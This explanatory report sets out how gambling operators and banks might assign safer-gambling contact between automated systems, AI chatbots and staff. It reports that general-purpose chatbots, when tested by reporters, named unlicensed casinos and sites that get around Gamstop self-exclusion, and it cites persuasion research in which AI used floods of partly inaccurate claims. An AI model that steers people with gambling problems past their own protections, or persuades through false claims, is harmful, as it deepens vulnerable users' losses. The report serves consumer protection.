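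The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give up money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The result gives some reason to think that an AI system could persuade a gambler to stop for the night, since that also means giving up something he wants now. But the participants were paid and had agreed to chat, and £1 is a small sacrifice. The effects also faded. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. After five to ten months, most of the AI's effect on policy views had gone, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

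An operator that lets an AI system hold the conversation should help the customer turn a decision into a limit or a block before the conversation ends. The limit or block stays in place even when the arguments no longer persuade him, so less depends on whether he would keep a promise to a machine.

The AI in these experiments persuaded people by talking at length, not by listening to them. In the policy conversations, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

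Persuading people with a large number of claims is close to the opposite of motivational interviewing, so an operator cannot assume that one system will be good at both. A chatbot told to make customers cut down might flood them with claims about addiction and debt, some of them false. If it instead lets customers find their own reasons, it is not using the method that worked in these experiments.

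Operators can use the same skill to sell gambling. In the experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), about 2,000 people each chose one of five books. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 22.4 and 61.2 percent picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Entain already uses a chatbot as a betting assistant in Brazil. An operator could turn a protective chatbot into a sales assistant by changing a few lines of its instructions, and the customer would still get the same window and friendly tone.

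It is also unclear how well AI persuades people who know they are talking to it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants they were talking to AI, whereas operators in the EU generally must tell customers. In a 2019 experiment that Choi and colleagues describe, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient employees did, but their success rate fell by 80 percent when they began by saying they were AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Neither finding comes from a conversation about the customer's own gambling.

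### Missed suicidal intent

Some of the people an operator contacts may be thinking about suicide, as the death of Luke Ashton shows. An employee who hears a customer's voice break can stop talking about limits and get help. A text-based system has only the words, and people in danger often don't say so plainly. A simple keyword filter would miss a customer who writes that his family would be better off without him.

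The Gabi team tested for this before the trial. They wrote direct and indirect messages based on real case notes, and psychiatrists and nurses from outside the team judged the chatbot's replies. When a reply was inappropriate, the raters explained why and wrote a better one, which the team used to improve the chatbot. Weragoda does not report how many replies were inappropriate.

In an early test in July 2024, a tester wrote a direct statement of suicidal intent. The chatbot asked whether the situation was critical and gave the emergency numbers only after the tester had answered. A person who closed the chat at that question would not have received the numbers in the conversation. Gabi's page also displays crisis numbers below the chat, which protects users even when the model misinterprets their messages.

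Passing such tests does not prove that a system is safe. If it handles 100 test messages correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, and real customers will write things that the testers did not think of. An operator also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

### Advice that helps someone gamble

*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, March 2026) is an investigation for the journalism organisation Investigate Europe. Over two weeks, reporters asked seven leading chatbots in ten European countries for casinos with the biggest bonuses or without age checks, among other things. In three quarters of the replies, the chatbots recommended gambling sites not licensed in Europe.

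The most troubling request was for casinos "not on Gamstop". Gamstop lets people in the UK bar themselves from all licensed gambling sites, so someone who asks for a way around it may well have a gambling problem. All seven chatbots named sites that people could use to get around the scheme, though some added warnings. Across the investigation, Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed sites. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to facilitate illicit behaviour and offered lawful alternatives, but the reporters describe it listing casinos outside Gamstop and warning players to do their own safety checks.

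CARE, a British campaign group, summarises the Guardian's part of the investigation in *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026). The summary also reports that only two of the five chatbots in the UK test told users what to do if they were worried about their gambling.

The reporters deliberately asked for such sites, and they tested general-purpose chatbots, not systems that an operator had restricted to customer protection. Gabi turned down similar requests. But an operator that builds on a general model has to remove this behaviour. Besides refusing to name competitors, the system must refuse to recommend games on the operator's own site, to explain how to win back losses, or to help a customer get around a limit he set himself.

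### When nobody is there at night

A chatbot is most useful when staff are least likely to be there to correct it. Gabi's therapists worked on weekdays, so they would not have read a conversation from 3 a.m. on Saturday until Monday morning. Outside office hours, Gabi gave users the number of an all-night gambling helpline.

A telephone number is much better than nothing, but it leaves the next step to a customer who may have chosen the chatbot to avoid speaking to a person. An operator could instead pay a helpline or its own staff to be on call, and let the chatbot connect the customer directly. An operator that can't do this should not use the chatbot to ask customers about their feelings at night. It can still send a prepared message, impose a temporary restriction where the account record justifies one, and display a crisis number. The chatbot also needs a fixed response for customers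 who disclose a crisis anyway, since they may do so in reply to a routine question about deposits.

### What an operator can defend now

An AI conversation is most defensible when the customer starts it, or accepts a clear offer, and it covers a narrow set of tasks. The system can explain his spending, help him set a limit or exclude himself, and tell him where to get help. It should be able to tighten the protections on his account but never loosen them, so a customer who asks it at 3 a.m. to raise his limit has to wait for an employee. It should have no access to bonuses, odds or promotions, and the sales department should not be able to edit its instructions.

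Someone also has to be able to take over whenever the system is in use. At any sign of danger to life, the system should show the emergency numbers immediately, without asking a question first, and alert the person on duty. Staff should read the other conversations soon enough to act on them, and the operator should limit the number of conversations to what staff can read in that time.

Operators have good reason to wait before using AI to start conversations with flagged customers. No study described here shows that such conversations reduce gambling, whereas a randomised trial supports calls by trained staff. The Chinese experiment also gives a reason to doubt that trying AI first is harmless. If a poor conversation with a machine makes a customer less willing to listen to the employee who rings the next day, the operator has weakened its best method.

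Waiting has drawbacks too, because many flagged customers will never get a call, and some who would refuse one might type a few sentences to a chatbot. Customers can already ask a general-purpose chatbot about gambling, without any therapist reading the answers. A supervised trial comparing an AI conversation with a prepared message would be reasonable for people whom staff can't reach. Outside such a trial, an operator should let the customer decide whether to start a conversation with the chatbot.

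## Assigning each kind of contact and checking the result

An operator that lets customers start a conversation with a chatbot still has to decide who or what handles every other kind of contact. It should decide this for each action separately, because a system that is reliable enough to send a message about deposits may not be reliable enough to close an account. A workable procedure has seven steps:

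1. List every action the company could take, including those that involve no contact, such as stopping bonus offers.
2. Rate each action for urgency, reversibility, intrusiveness and need for dialogue.
3. Set how certain the company must be before it takes the action.
4. Assign the action to one of the four arrangements.
5. Set a time limit for staff, and decide what the system does if they miss it.
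6. Name the person who takes over, and by when.
7. Keep the contact separate from marketing.

### Rating each action

Urgency depends on how much the customer could lose while the company waits. Reversibility depends on how completely the company can undo a mistake. A letter can be harder to undo than a deposit block, because staff can lift a mistaken block in a minute but can't take back what a customer's wife learned by opening the letter. Intrusiveness is how much the action interferes with the customer's choices or private life. An action needs dialogue if the right next step depends on something only the customer can tell the company.

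A person should take any action that needs dialogue or is hard to undo, while the system can automatically take actions that are urgent and easy to undo. Staff approval suits messages that can wait and that draw on information from outside the account record, such as a bereavement the customer mentioned in a chat, because an employee may notice that the information is out of date or the wording is tactless.

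| Action | Urgency | Easy to undo? | Intrusiveness | Need for dialogue | Certainty required | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop marketing and bonuses | High | Yes | Low | None | Low: any flag | Automatic, without contact |
| Message with the customer's own figures | Medium | Mostly, if only he sees it | Low | Low | Low: any flag, if the figures are correct | Automatic contact |
| Message about something he told the company | Low | No | Medium | Some | The company has confirmed the fact | Staff-approved contact |
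| Explain his spending or set a limit at his request | Medium | Yes | Low | Some | None, because he asked | Automated conversation, with a person on call |
| Care call | Medium | No | Medium | High | Medium: a high place on the ranked list | Staff-led contact |
| Temporary deposit block | High | Yes | High | None at first | High: recorded events as well as a score | Automatic, then staff-led |
| Lasting limit or account closure | Low once a temporary block is in place | Partly | Very high | High | Very high: a full review | Staff-led contact |
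| Response to a mention of suicide | Immediate | No | High | Very high | Very low: any plausible mention | Staff-led, with crisis numbers shown automatically |

Dutch operators already have to weigh whether a measure is necessary, effective and proportionate, as the regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (2026), noted in a decision about the operator Hillside. The regulator also lists the player's reaction to earlier measures as a factor. A customer who has closed three messages, for example, probably needs a call more than a fourth message.

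The certainty column follows the break-even rule for contact, which requires a larger share of flags to be correct the more a mistaken action harms the customer. An operator can estimate that share by asking a random sample of flagged customers to complete the PGSI. If 29 of 100 are in trouble, the true share probably lies between 20 and 38 percent. Narrowing that range to 5 points either side of the estimate takes about 320 completed questionnaires. People who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse, so even a large sample gives only a rough figure.

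### How long the system should wait for staff

The company can base the time limit for staff to reach a case on how fast the customer is losing money. It decides how much more he may lose before they reach it, then divides that sum by his hourly or weekly losses. The man who lost £2,000 between midnight and 3 a.m. was losing about £667 an hour, so if the company accepts a further £500, staff have 45 minutes. For a customer who loses £100 a week, they would have five weeks. A fixed sum would let customers with little money lose too much, so the company could instead use a multiple of what the customer normally loses in a week.

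The time limit has to include the time that manual action takes, which the Gambling Commission tells operators to allow for. If an employee needs 20 minutes to read an account and decide, she has to open the case within 25 minutes to meet a 45-minute limit. If nobody is on duty, the system should act at once, because waiting has no benefit.

Dutch gambling operators can have one time limit for stopping a player's losses and a much longer one for discussing them with the player. SBC News' *Netherlands launches new responsible gambling policy with immediate effect* (2024) reports that operators must monitor play around the clock and intervene within an hour of signals of possible addiction. For the formal conversation with the player, the regulator Kansspelautoriteit's *Guidance ‘Persoonlijk onderhoud’* (2026) expects operators to seek contact within days or weeks in most cases, not months.

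The times in this table are starting points that an operator should adjust, not research findings.

| Situation | Time for staff | If they miss it | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of suicide | 2 minutes | The alert goes to the next person on call, then to a crisis service under contract | Trained employee on call |
| Heavy losses now, staff on duty | 45 minutes | The system blocks deposits | Safer gambling team |
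| Heavy losses now, nobody on duty | None | The system blocks deposits at once | First employee on the morning shift |
| Temporary block in force | 2 hours from the start of the shift | The block stays, and the case goes to a manager | Manager on duty |
| Customer waiting for a care call | 2 weeks | The system sends updated figures and offers a choice of call times | Calling team |

"Who takes over" should be a named person on a rota, with a deputy, because a specific person has to answer each alert. That person needs the record of earlier contacts. The Gambling Commission also wants operators to record when staff postpone a contact, for example because the customer was agitated. Otherwise the next employee may mistake the postponement for a decision to do nothing.

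### Keeping contact apart from marketing

Dutch gambling rules offer a model for separating protection from sales. Operators must have a risk analyst assess how addictive their games are. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Beleidsregel verantwoord spelen 2024* (2024), the regulator's policy rule on responsible gambling, bars this analyst from promoting the games or working on recruiting or keeping players. The analyst also may not take instructions from anyone pursuing interests other than player protection.

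The rule covers only the analyst, but an operator can apply it to everyone who sets thresholds, writes messages or reviews blocks. Staff who call customers should not earn a bonus for those who stay. The marketing department needs to know which customers it must not write to, but not their risk scores or the reasons.

### A block first, then a human decision

Percy and colleagues urge human involvement in grave decisions such as closing an account, but the man losing £667 an hour is the customer who would be harmed most by waiting for a human. The company can meet both needs by splitting his case into two decisions. The system can impose a temporary restriction tonight, because stopping the losses is urgent and the restriction is easy to undo. A person should decide what happens to his account afterwards, since that decision is grave but can wait until morning.

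Dutch operators already have to work roughly this way. They must block a player within an hour of reasonably suspecting excessive gambling or addiction, and keep the block until they have established that the suspicion no longer holds, according to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Onderzoek naar de invulling van het persoonlijk onderhoud* (2026), a study of the formal conversations. The regulator also recommends blocking players as soon as the operator invites them to talk.

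A block may also lead more customers to speak with the operator by phone. Five of the six operators in the study said few players respond to an invitation, and the three that gave figures put the response rate at 15 to 30 percent. Operators reported that blocked players call back or answer sooner, but did not compare them with similar players who were not blocked, so the size of this effect is unknown.

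A serious objection to automatic blocks is that a blocked customer can open an account with another operator or an illegal site within minutes. Treatment organisations told the Kansspelautoriteit that they see players switch operators after an invitation to talk. The regulator replies that this risk does not release an operator from its duty of care. That is a good answer about duty, but it doesn't show that blocking reduces the customer's total losses.

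The block can also affect the wrong people. The Dutch definition of reasonable suspicion is broad, since a single signal is enough if it gives reasonable doubt about the player's ability to resist the urge to gamble excessively. If an operator blocked everyone the model flagged in the earlier example, it would block 4,850 people who were not in trouble. The table therefore requires recorded events as well as a score.

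A customer who wants his account unblocked has a reason to lie. One former gambler told the Kansspelautoriteit that he saw the conversation mainly as a formality to regain access, and treatment organisations expect addicted players to deny the problem. Staff should therefore not lift a block just because the conversation took place. At one Dutch operator, a manager must assess the case before the player may gamble again.

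Human review may also be a weak safeguard. An employee with forty blocks to review may leave them all in place because nobody will blame her, or lift them all because the company loses money while they last. The operator can have a second employee decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the first employee's decisions. If the two often disagree, customers' access depends too much on who is on shift.

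The objection about autonomy could be weaker if customers chose the restriction themselves. GambleAware, a British gambling harms charity, published a proposal to act before players reach a "hot state". Players would set a limit on money or time before they begin, and exceeding it would restrict play or trigger a strong message, perhaps one they had recorded for themselves. A customer who agreed at noon to a block after £500 of losses has little reason to object when it takes effect at 3 a.m. But customers in trouble may set the limit so high that they never reach it, so the operator still needs its own rule.

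None of the trials described here tested whether a temporary restriction followed by a human decision reduces a person's total gambling. The arrangement is reasonable for severe cases, and operators should measure its effect.

### A moderate rise in play

Suppose a woman normally deposits £40 a week. For three weeks she has deposited about £80, and she now plays after midnight. Her score is above the low threshold but below the one for calls. She could lose perhaps £40 a week more than usual while the company waits, but the change quite likely has a harmless explanation.

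The system should show her a message with the two figures the next time she plays, offer a limit, and stop sending her bonuses. No employee needs to approve these steps. After four weeks, the system compares her deposits with those of similar customers who received no message, because her deposits might have fallen anyway. If her deposits are still rising, her case moves to the call list.

Staff have good reason to call people like her sooner when they have time. Treatment organisations told the Kansspelautoriteit that players who take risks but are not yet addicted are more open to a conversation. An addiction specialist who advised the regulator suggested holding the formal conversation when a player shows two of the nine signs of gambling disorder, although a diagnosis requires four. The regulator also allows an ordinary conversation at this stage, in which staff need not cover all the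 legally required subjects.

If an employee does call, the employee may learn that the woman has started working nights. The Kansspelautoriteit gives a similar example of a player who comes home from a night shift and gambles from 5:30 to 6:00 a.m. The night shift explains half an hour of play at that time, but not more frequent play or play at other hours. The employee should record when, how long and how often the woman plays, because someone who reads only "night worker, no concern" could overlook a much more serious change a year later.

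### Very large deposits at night

When the man makes his sixth deposit at 3 a.m., he triggers a rule that staff wrote in advance. The rule applies when a customer makes six deposits in one night and loses at least £1,500 and at least four times his usual amount. A second rule applies a fixed ceiling to everyone, because a customer who has always lost large amounts will never reach four times his usual level.

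1. At 3:00 a.m., the system blocks further deposits and play but leaves withdrawals open. It also stops all marketing to him.
2. At the same moment, it shows him a message with his deposits and losses, a button to contest the block, and the number of an all-night helpline.
3. At 8:00 a.m., the case stands at the top of the list. An employee reads the account and earlier contacts, and decides whether the block should stay until they have spoken.
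4. She rings when he is likely to answer. A man who gambled until 3 a.m. may be asleep at 8, and the Kansspelautoriteit suggests seeking contact at times when the player is usually active.
5. If he doesn't answer, the block stays. She tries again and offers a live chat, which the Dutch regulator accepts as an alternative for people it is hard to reach by phone. It considers e-mail alone undesirable, because staff can't easily ask follow-up questions.
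6. After the conversation, she lifts the block, replaces it with a limit, or closes the account, and records why.

The customer may tell the employee that he is fine and can afford his gambling. The Kansspelautoriteit expects operators to try to verify such statements, and to intervene whenever they doubt them. The employee could ask him to estimate his losses for the past month before telling him the actual figure. If he says £1,000 and the record shows £6,000, she has much less reason to believe that his gambling is under control.

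The operator does not need to send the customer three gentle messages before blocking him. The Dutch regulator states that operators do not have to escalate step by step, and the British rules also allow strong action as the first response.

### A message that mentions suicide

A customer writes to live chat at 11 p.m.: "If I don't win this back there's no point being here." His risk score is low, but the system should still immediately show him the emergency and crisis numbers and alert the trained employee on call. She takes over the chat, asks him directly whether he is thinking about suicide, and offers to ring him.

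If he is in immediate danger, she tells him that a colleague is calling the emergency services and keeps him talking in the meantime. Under the Gambling Commission's guidance, operators should have processes for identifying and escalating suicide risk, including referral to emergency services where necessary. Samaritans, the British suicide prevention charity, advises operators to make a team responsible for reducing the risk and to train all staff. It also advises caution in every customer contact, because an operator may not know about the other pressures in a customer's life.

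Automatic action has a smaller role here than in the case of the night deposits. If the system blocked the account and closed the chat, it might stop his losses but also cut off the one conversation he had started. The employee should decide when to pause his gambling and explain the pause to him as she does it. If she does not answer the alert within two minutes, the system should pass it to another person, not to a chatbot.

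Some alerts will be false, since people also write that a slot machine is "killing" them. An employee can usually recognize a false alert in seconds, so the company can accept many of them to avoid missing a real one. After a conversation in which the alert was real, someone should arrange to contact the customer the next day, even if his account has been closed.

### A bank customer

A woman's wages of £2,400 reach her current account on Friday. By midnight she has paid £700 to each of three gambling companies, and on Monday her rent payment fails. Even under the final British thresholds, none of the companies would have to order a financial risk assessment, because each received less than £1,000. Her bank can see all three payments and the failed rent payment.

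The bank has good evidence of financial trouble but weaker evidence of a gambling problem. It can't see her bets or how long she played, and any money she won may still be in her gambling accounts. Staff should therefore start a call by raising the missed rent. If she mentions gambling, they can offer to block gambling payments and tell her where to get help.

A bank needs to take more care with restrictions. Blocking her whole account would stop her from buying food, so the block should cover only payments to gambling companies. She also never agreed to let her bank judge how she spends her wages, and she can still use her account to pay for anything legal, so the bank should normally let her choose the block. It can automatically message her about the failed payment and stop advertising loans to her, but staff should lead any conversation about gambling. If the account is joint, the bank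 must not name the gambling companies in a message that her husband may read.

A bank's main advantage is that it loses no betting revenue when a customer stops gambling. All three treatment organisations in the Kansspelautoriteit study favoured having an outside party hold these conversations, and 13 of the 21 current and former gamblers surveyed would have liked an independent organisation to do it. They mentioned its lack of commercial interest and greater credibility. The survey sample was very small and came from one treatment provider, and the question was about an independent or treatment organisation, not a bank.

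A bank also has something to gain, because it may earn interest if she borrows to cover the rent. The employee who calls her should therefore have no target for selling credit.

### Signs that an arrangement is failing

Even a sensible assignment can fail in use, and an operator can look for signs of failure before a regulator finds them. The Kansspelautoriteit (2026) imposed a fine of €886,000 on the gambling operator 711 for failing ten players between February 2022 and June 2024. The company fell short in analysing their play, choosing measures and holding conversations with them. An operator that checks only one of these stages could miss failures in the others.

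**Staff approve everything.** A high approval rate may mean that the proposals are good, so the operator should test the approvers. It can add drafts with a deliberate error, such as another customer's loss figure, and intercept them before they go out. An employee who catches half of these errors has about a 3 percent chance of missing five in a row. If she does miss five, she probably has too many drafts to read or too little authority to reject them.

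If 600 cases a week enter a call list and staff attempt 500, 1,000 people are waiting after ten weeks. The average waiting time can still look acceptable if staff deal quickly with easy cases, so a manager should also watch the oldest severe case and the share of cases past their time limit. The operator can hire more callers, or raise the threshold for calls if people who no longer qualify still get a message. Quietly deleting old flags hides the backlog without reducing the number of people who need contact.

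**Messages go out but behaviour does not change.** The number of messages sent measures only the company's activity. In the Playtech study, Sarkar counted 38,952 rounds of contact for 7,809 players, or about five each over two years. Repeated contact can mean that the effect of earlier contact did not last, though some of those players may have had separate episodes of heavy gambling. British operators must check what each action did and strengthen the next one if it had too little effect. The system should therefore stop repeating a message after a set number of failures and hand the case to staff.

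**Monitoring can miss young adults.** Dutch News' *Gaming sites ‘not doing enough to prevent gambling addiction’* (2023) reports the regulator's finding that young adults did not always stand out in operators' monitoring, because their lower limits kept their figures small. The Kansspelautoriteit (2025) later fined Tulipa €750,000 for failing ten young adults. An operator should compare a 20-year-old with other 20-year-olds, and check how often customers in each age group are flagged, answer calls and later come to harm. Treatment workers suggest trying chat if young customers don't answer the phone.

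The Dutch study found that many operators needed a person to intervene, so problems at night or at the weekend could go unnoticed until too late. The operator should measure the time from alert to first action for each hour of the week, because a daily average can hide these delays. It should also send a test alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to check the response.

### Testing an automatic message against a staff call

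The most useful test for many operators would compare an automatic message with the same message followed by a staff call. A computer randomly assigns each newly flagged customer to one of the two groups before anyone tries to call. The operator then uses an intention-to-treat analysis, as in the Norsk Tipping trial, so customers who never answer still count in their assigned group.

The necessary number of customers depends on the difference the operator hopes to detect. In the Swedish study of telephone calls, 5 percent of customers who did not answer set a new or lower limit, compared with 10 percent of those who spoke to staff. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent, with an 80 percent chance of finding it if it exists and the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive, each group needs:

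*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

The 0.075 is the average of the two rates, and 0.925 is one minus that average. The 1.96 comes from the chosen risk of a false positive, and the 0.842 comes from the chosen chance of detection.

A team that attempts 500 calls a week could call 435 people in less than a week, but 435 is enough only if the whole group sets limits at the higher rate. If only 40 percent answer and the call has no effect on the rest, the rate in the called group rises only to 7 percent, and the test needs about 2,200 people in each group. Operators that plan for 435 without allowing for unanswered calls will probably find no effect, even if the calls work.

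The same method can test whether human approval improves messages. The system drafts a message for every customer in the test, then randomly either sends it at once or holds it for an employee to approve. The operator compares the two groups' later gambling, measures the delay, and counts the bad messages that staff stopped. If staff changed almost nothing and the approved messages arrived nine hours later, employees' time would be better spent on calls.

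The number of customers who set a limit is easy to count, but it is a weak measure because a customer can choose a limit far above anything he spends. Theoretical loss over at least three months is a better measure, though it covers only one operator. If a customer's losses fall by £300 a month with that operator and rise by £200 a month elsewhere, the real improvement is £100 a month.

A Dutch parliamentary paper published by Officiële bekendmakingen reports that the number of gambling accounts rose while the number of players did not. Some players may be opening more accounts to get round the limits on each one.

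The operator can ask a random sample from both groups about all their gambling and have them complete the PGSI after six months. The Gambling Commission already recommends following up a sample with such a questionnaire. Researchers from outside the company should do the interviews without knowing who received a call, because customers may tell the person who called them what that person hopes to hear. Some customers might also agree to share bank records, which would show payments to other operators.

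### The ethics of leaving people uncontacted

A group with no contact gives the clearest measure of what contact achieves, but it may leave people in trouble without help. Hakansson and colleagues, working in Sweden, thought this ethically doubtful and did not randomise. The argument for having such a group is that a company which never tests its contacts may give thousands of people something useless for years.

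Whether a test deprives customers of calls depends on what they would otherwise receive. If staff can attempt 500 calls a week and 6,830 people are waiting, most of them will have to wait anyway. The operator can call everyone in random order and compare the people called in the first week with those whose turn comes in the fourteenth, without denying anyone a call.

A random order can delay calls to the heaviest losers if staff would otherwise have called them first. The operator should therefore keep the most severe cases out of the draw and randomise only among people with similar losses and risk scores. The result then applies to those people and provides little evidence about the severe cases.

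A British operator would have trouble defending a group that received nothing, because operators must act in good time once they identify a risk. In the test of messages against calls, both groups get the message, the marketing stop and any temporary restriction that the rules require, and only one group also gets a call. If a customer's signs of risk become much worse, staff contact him at once, whichever group he is in, and the results still count him in the group the computer assigned him to.

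An ethics committee independent of the operator should approve the plan and decide whether customers must consent in advance. An outside reviewer should also check the results halfway through and have the power to stop the test if one group is clearly doing worse. The operator should publish the plan before the first call and the results afterwards, even if they show that its calls do not work.
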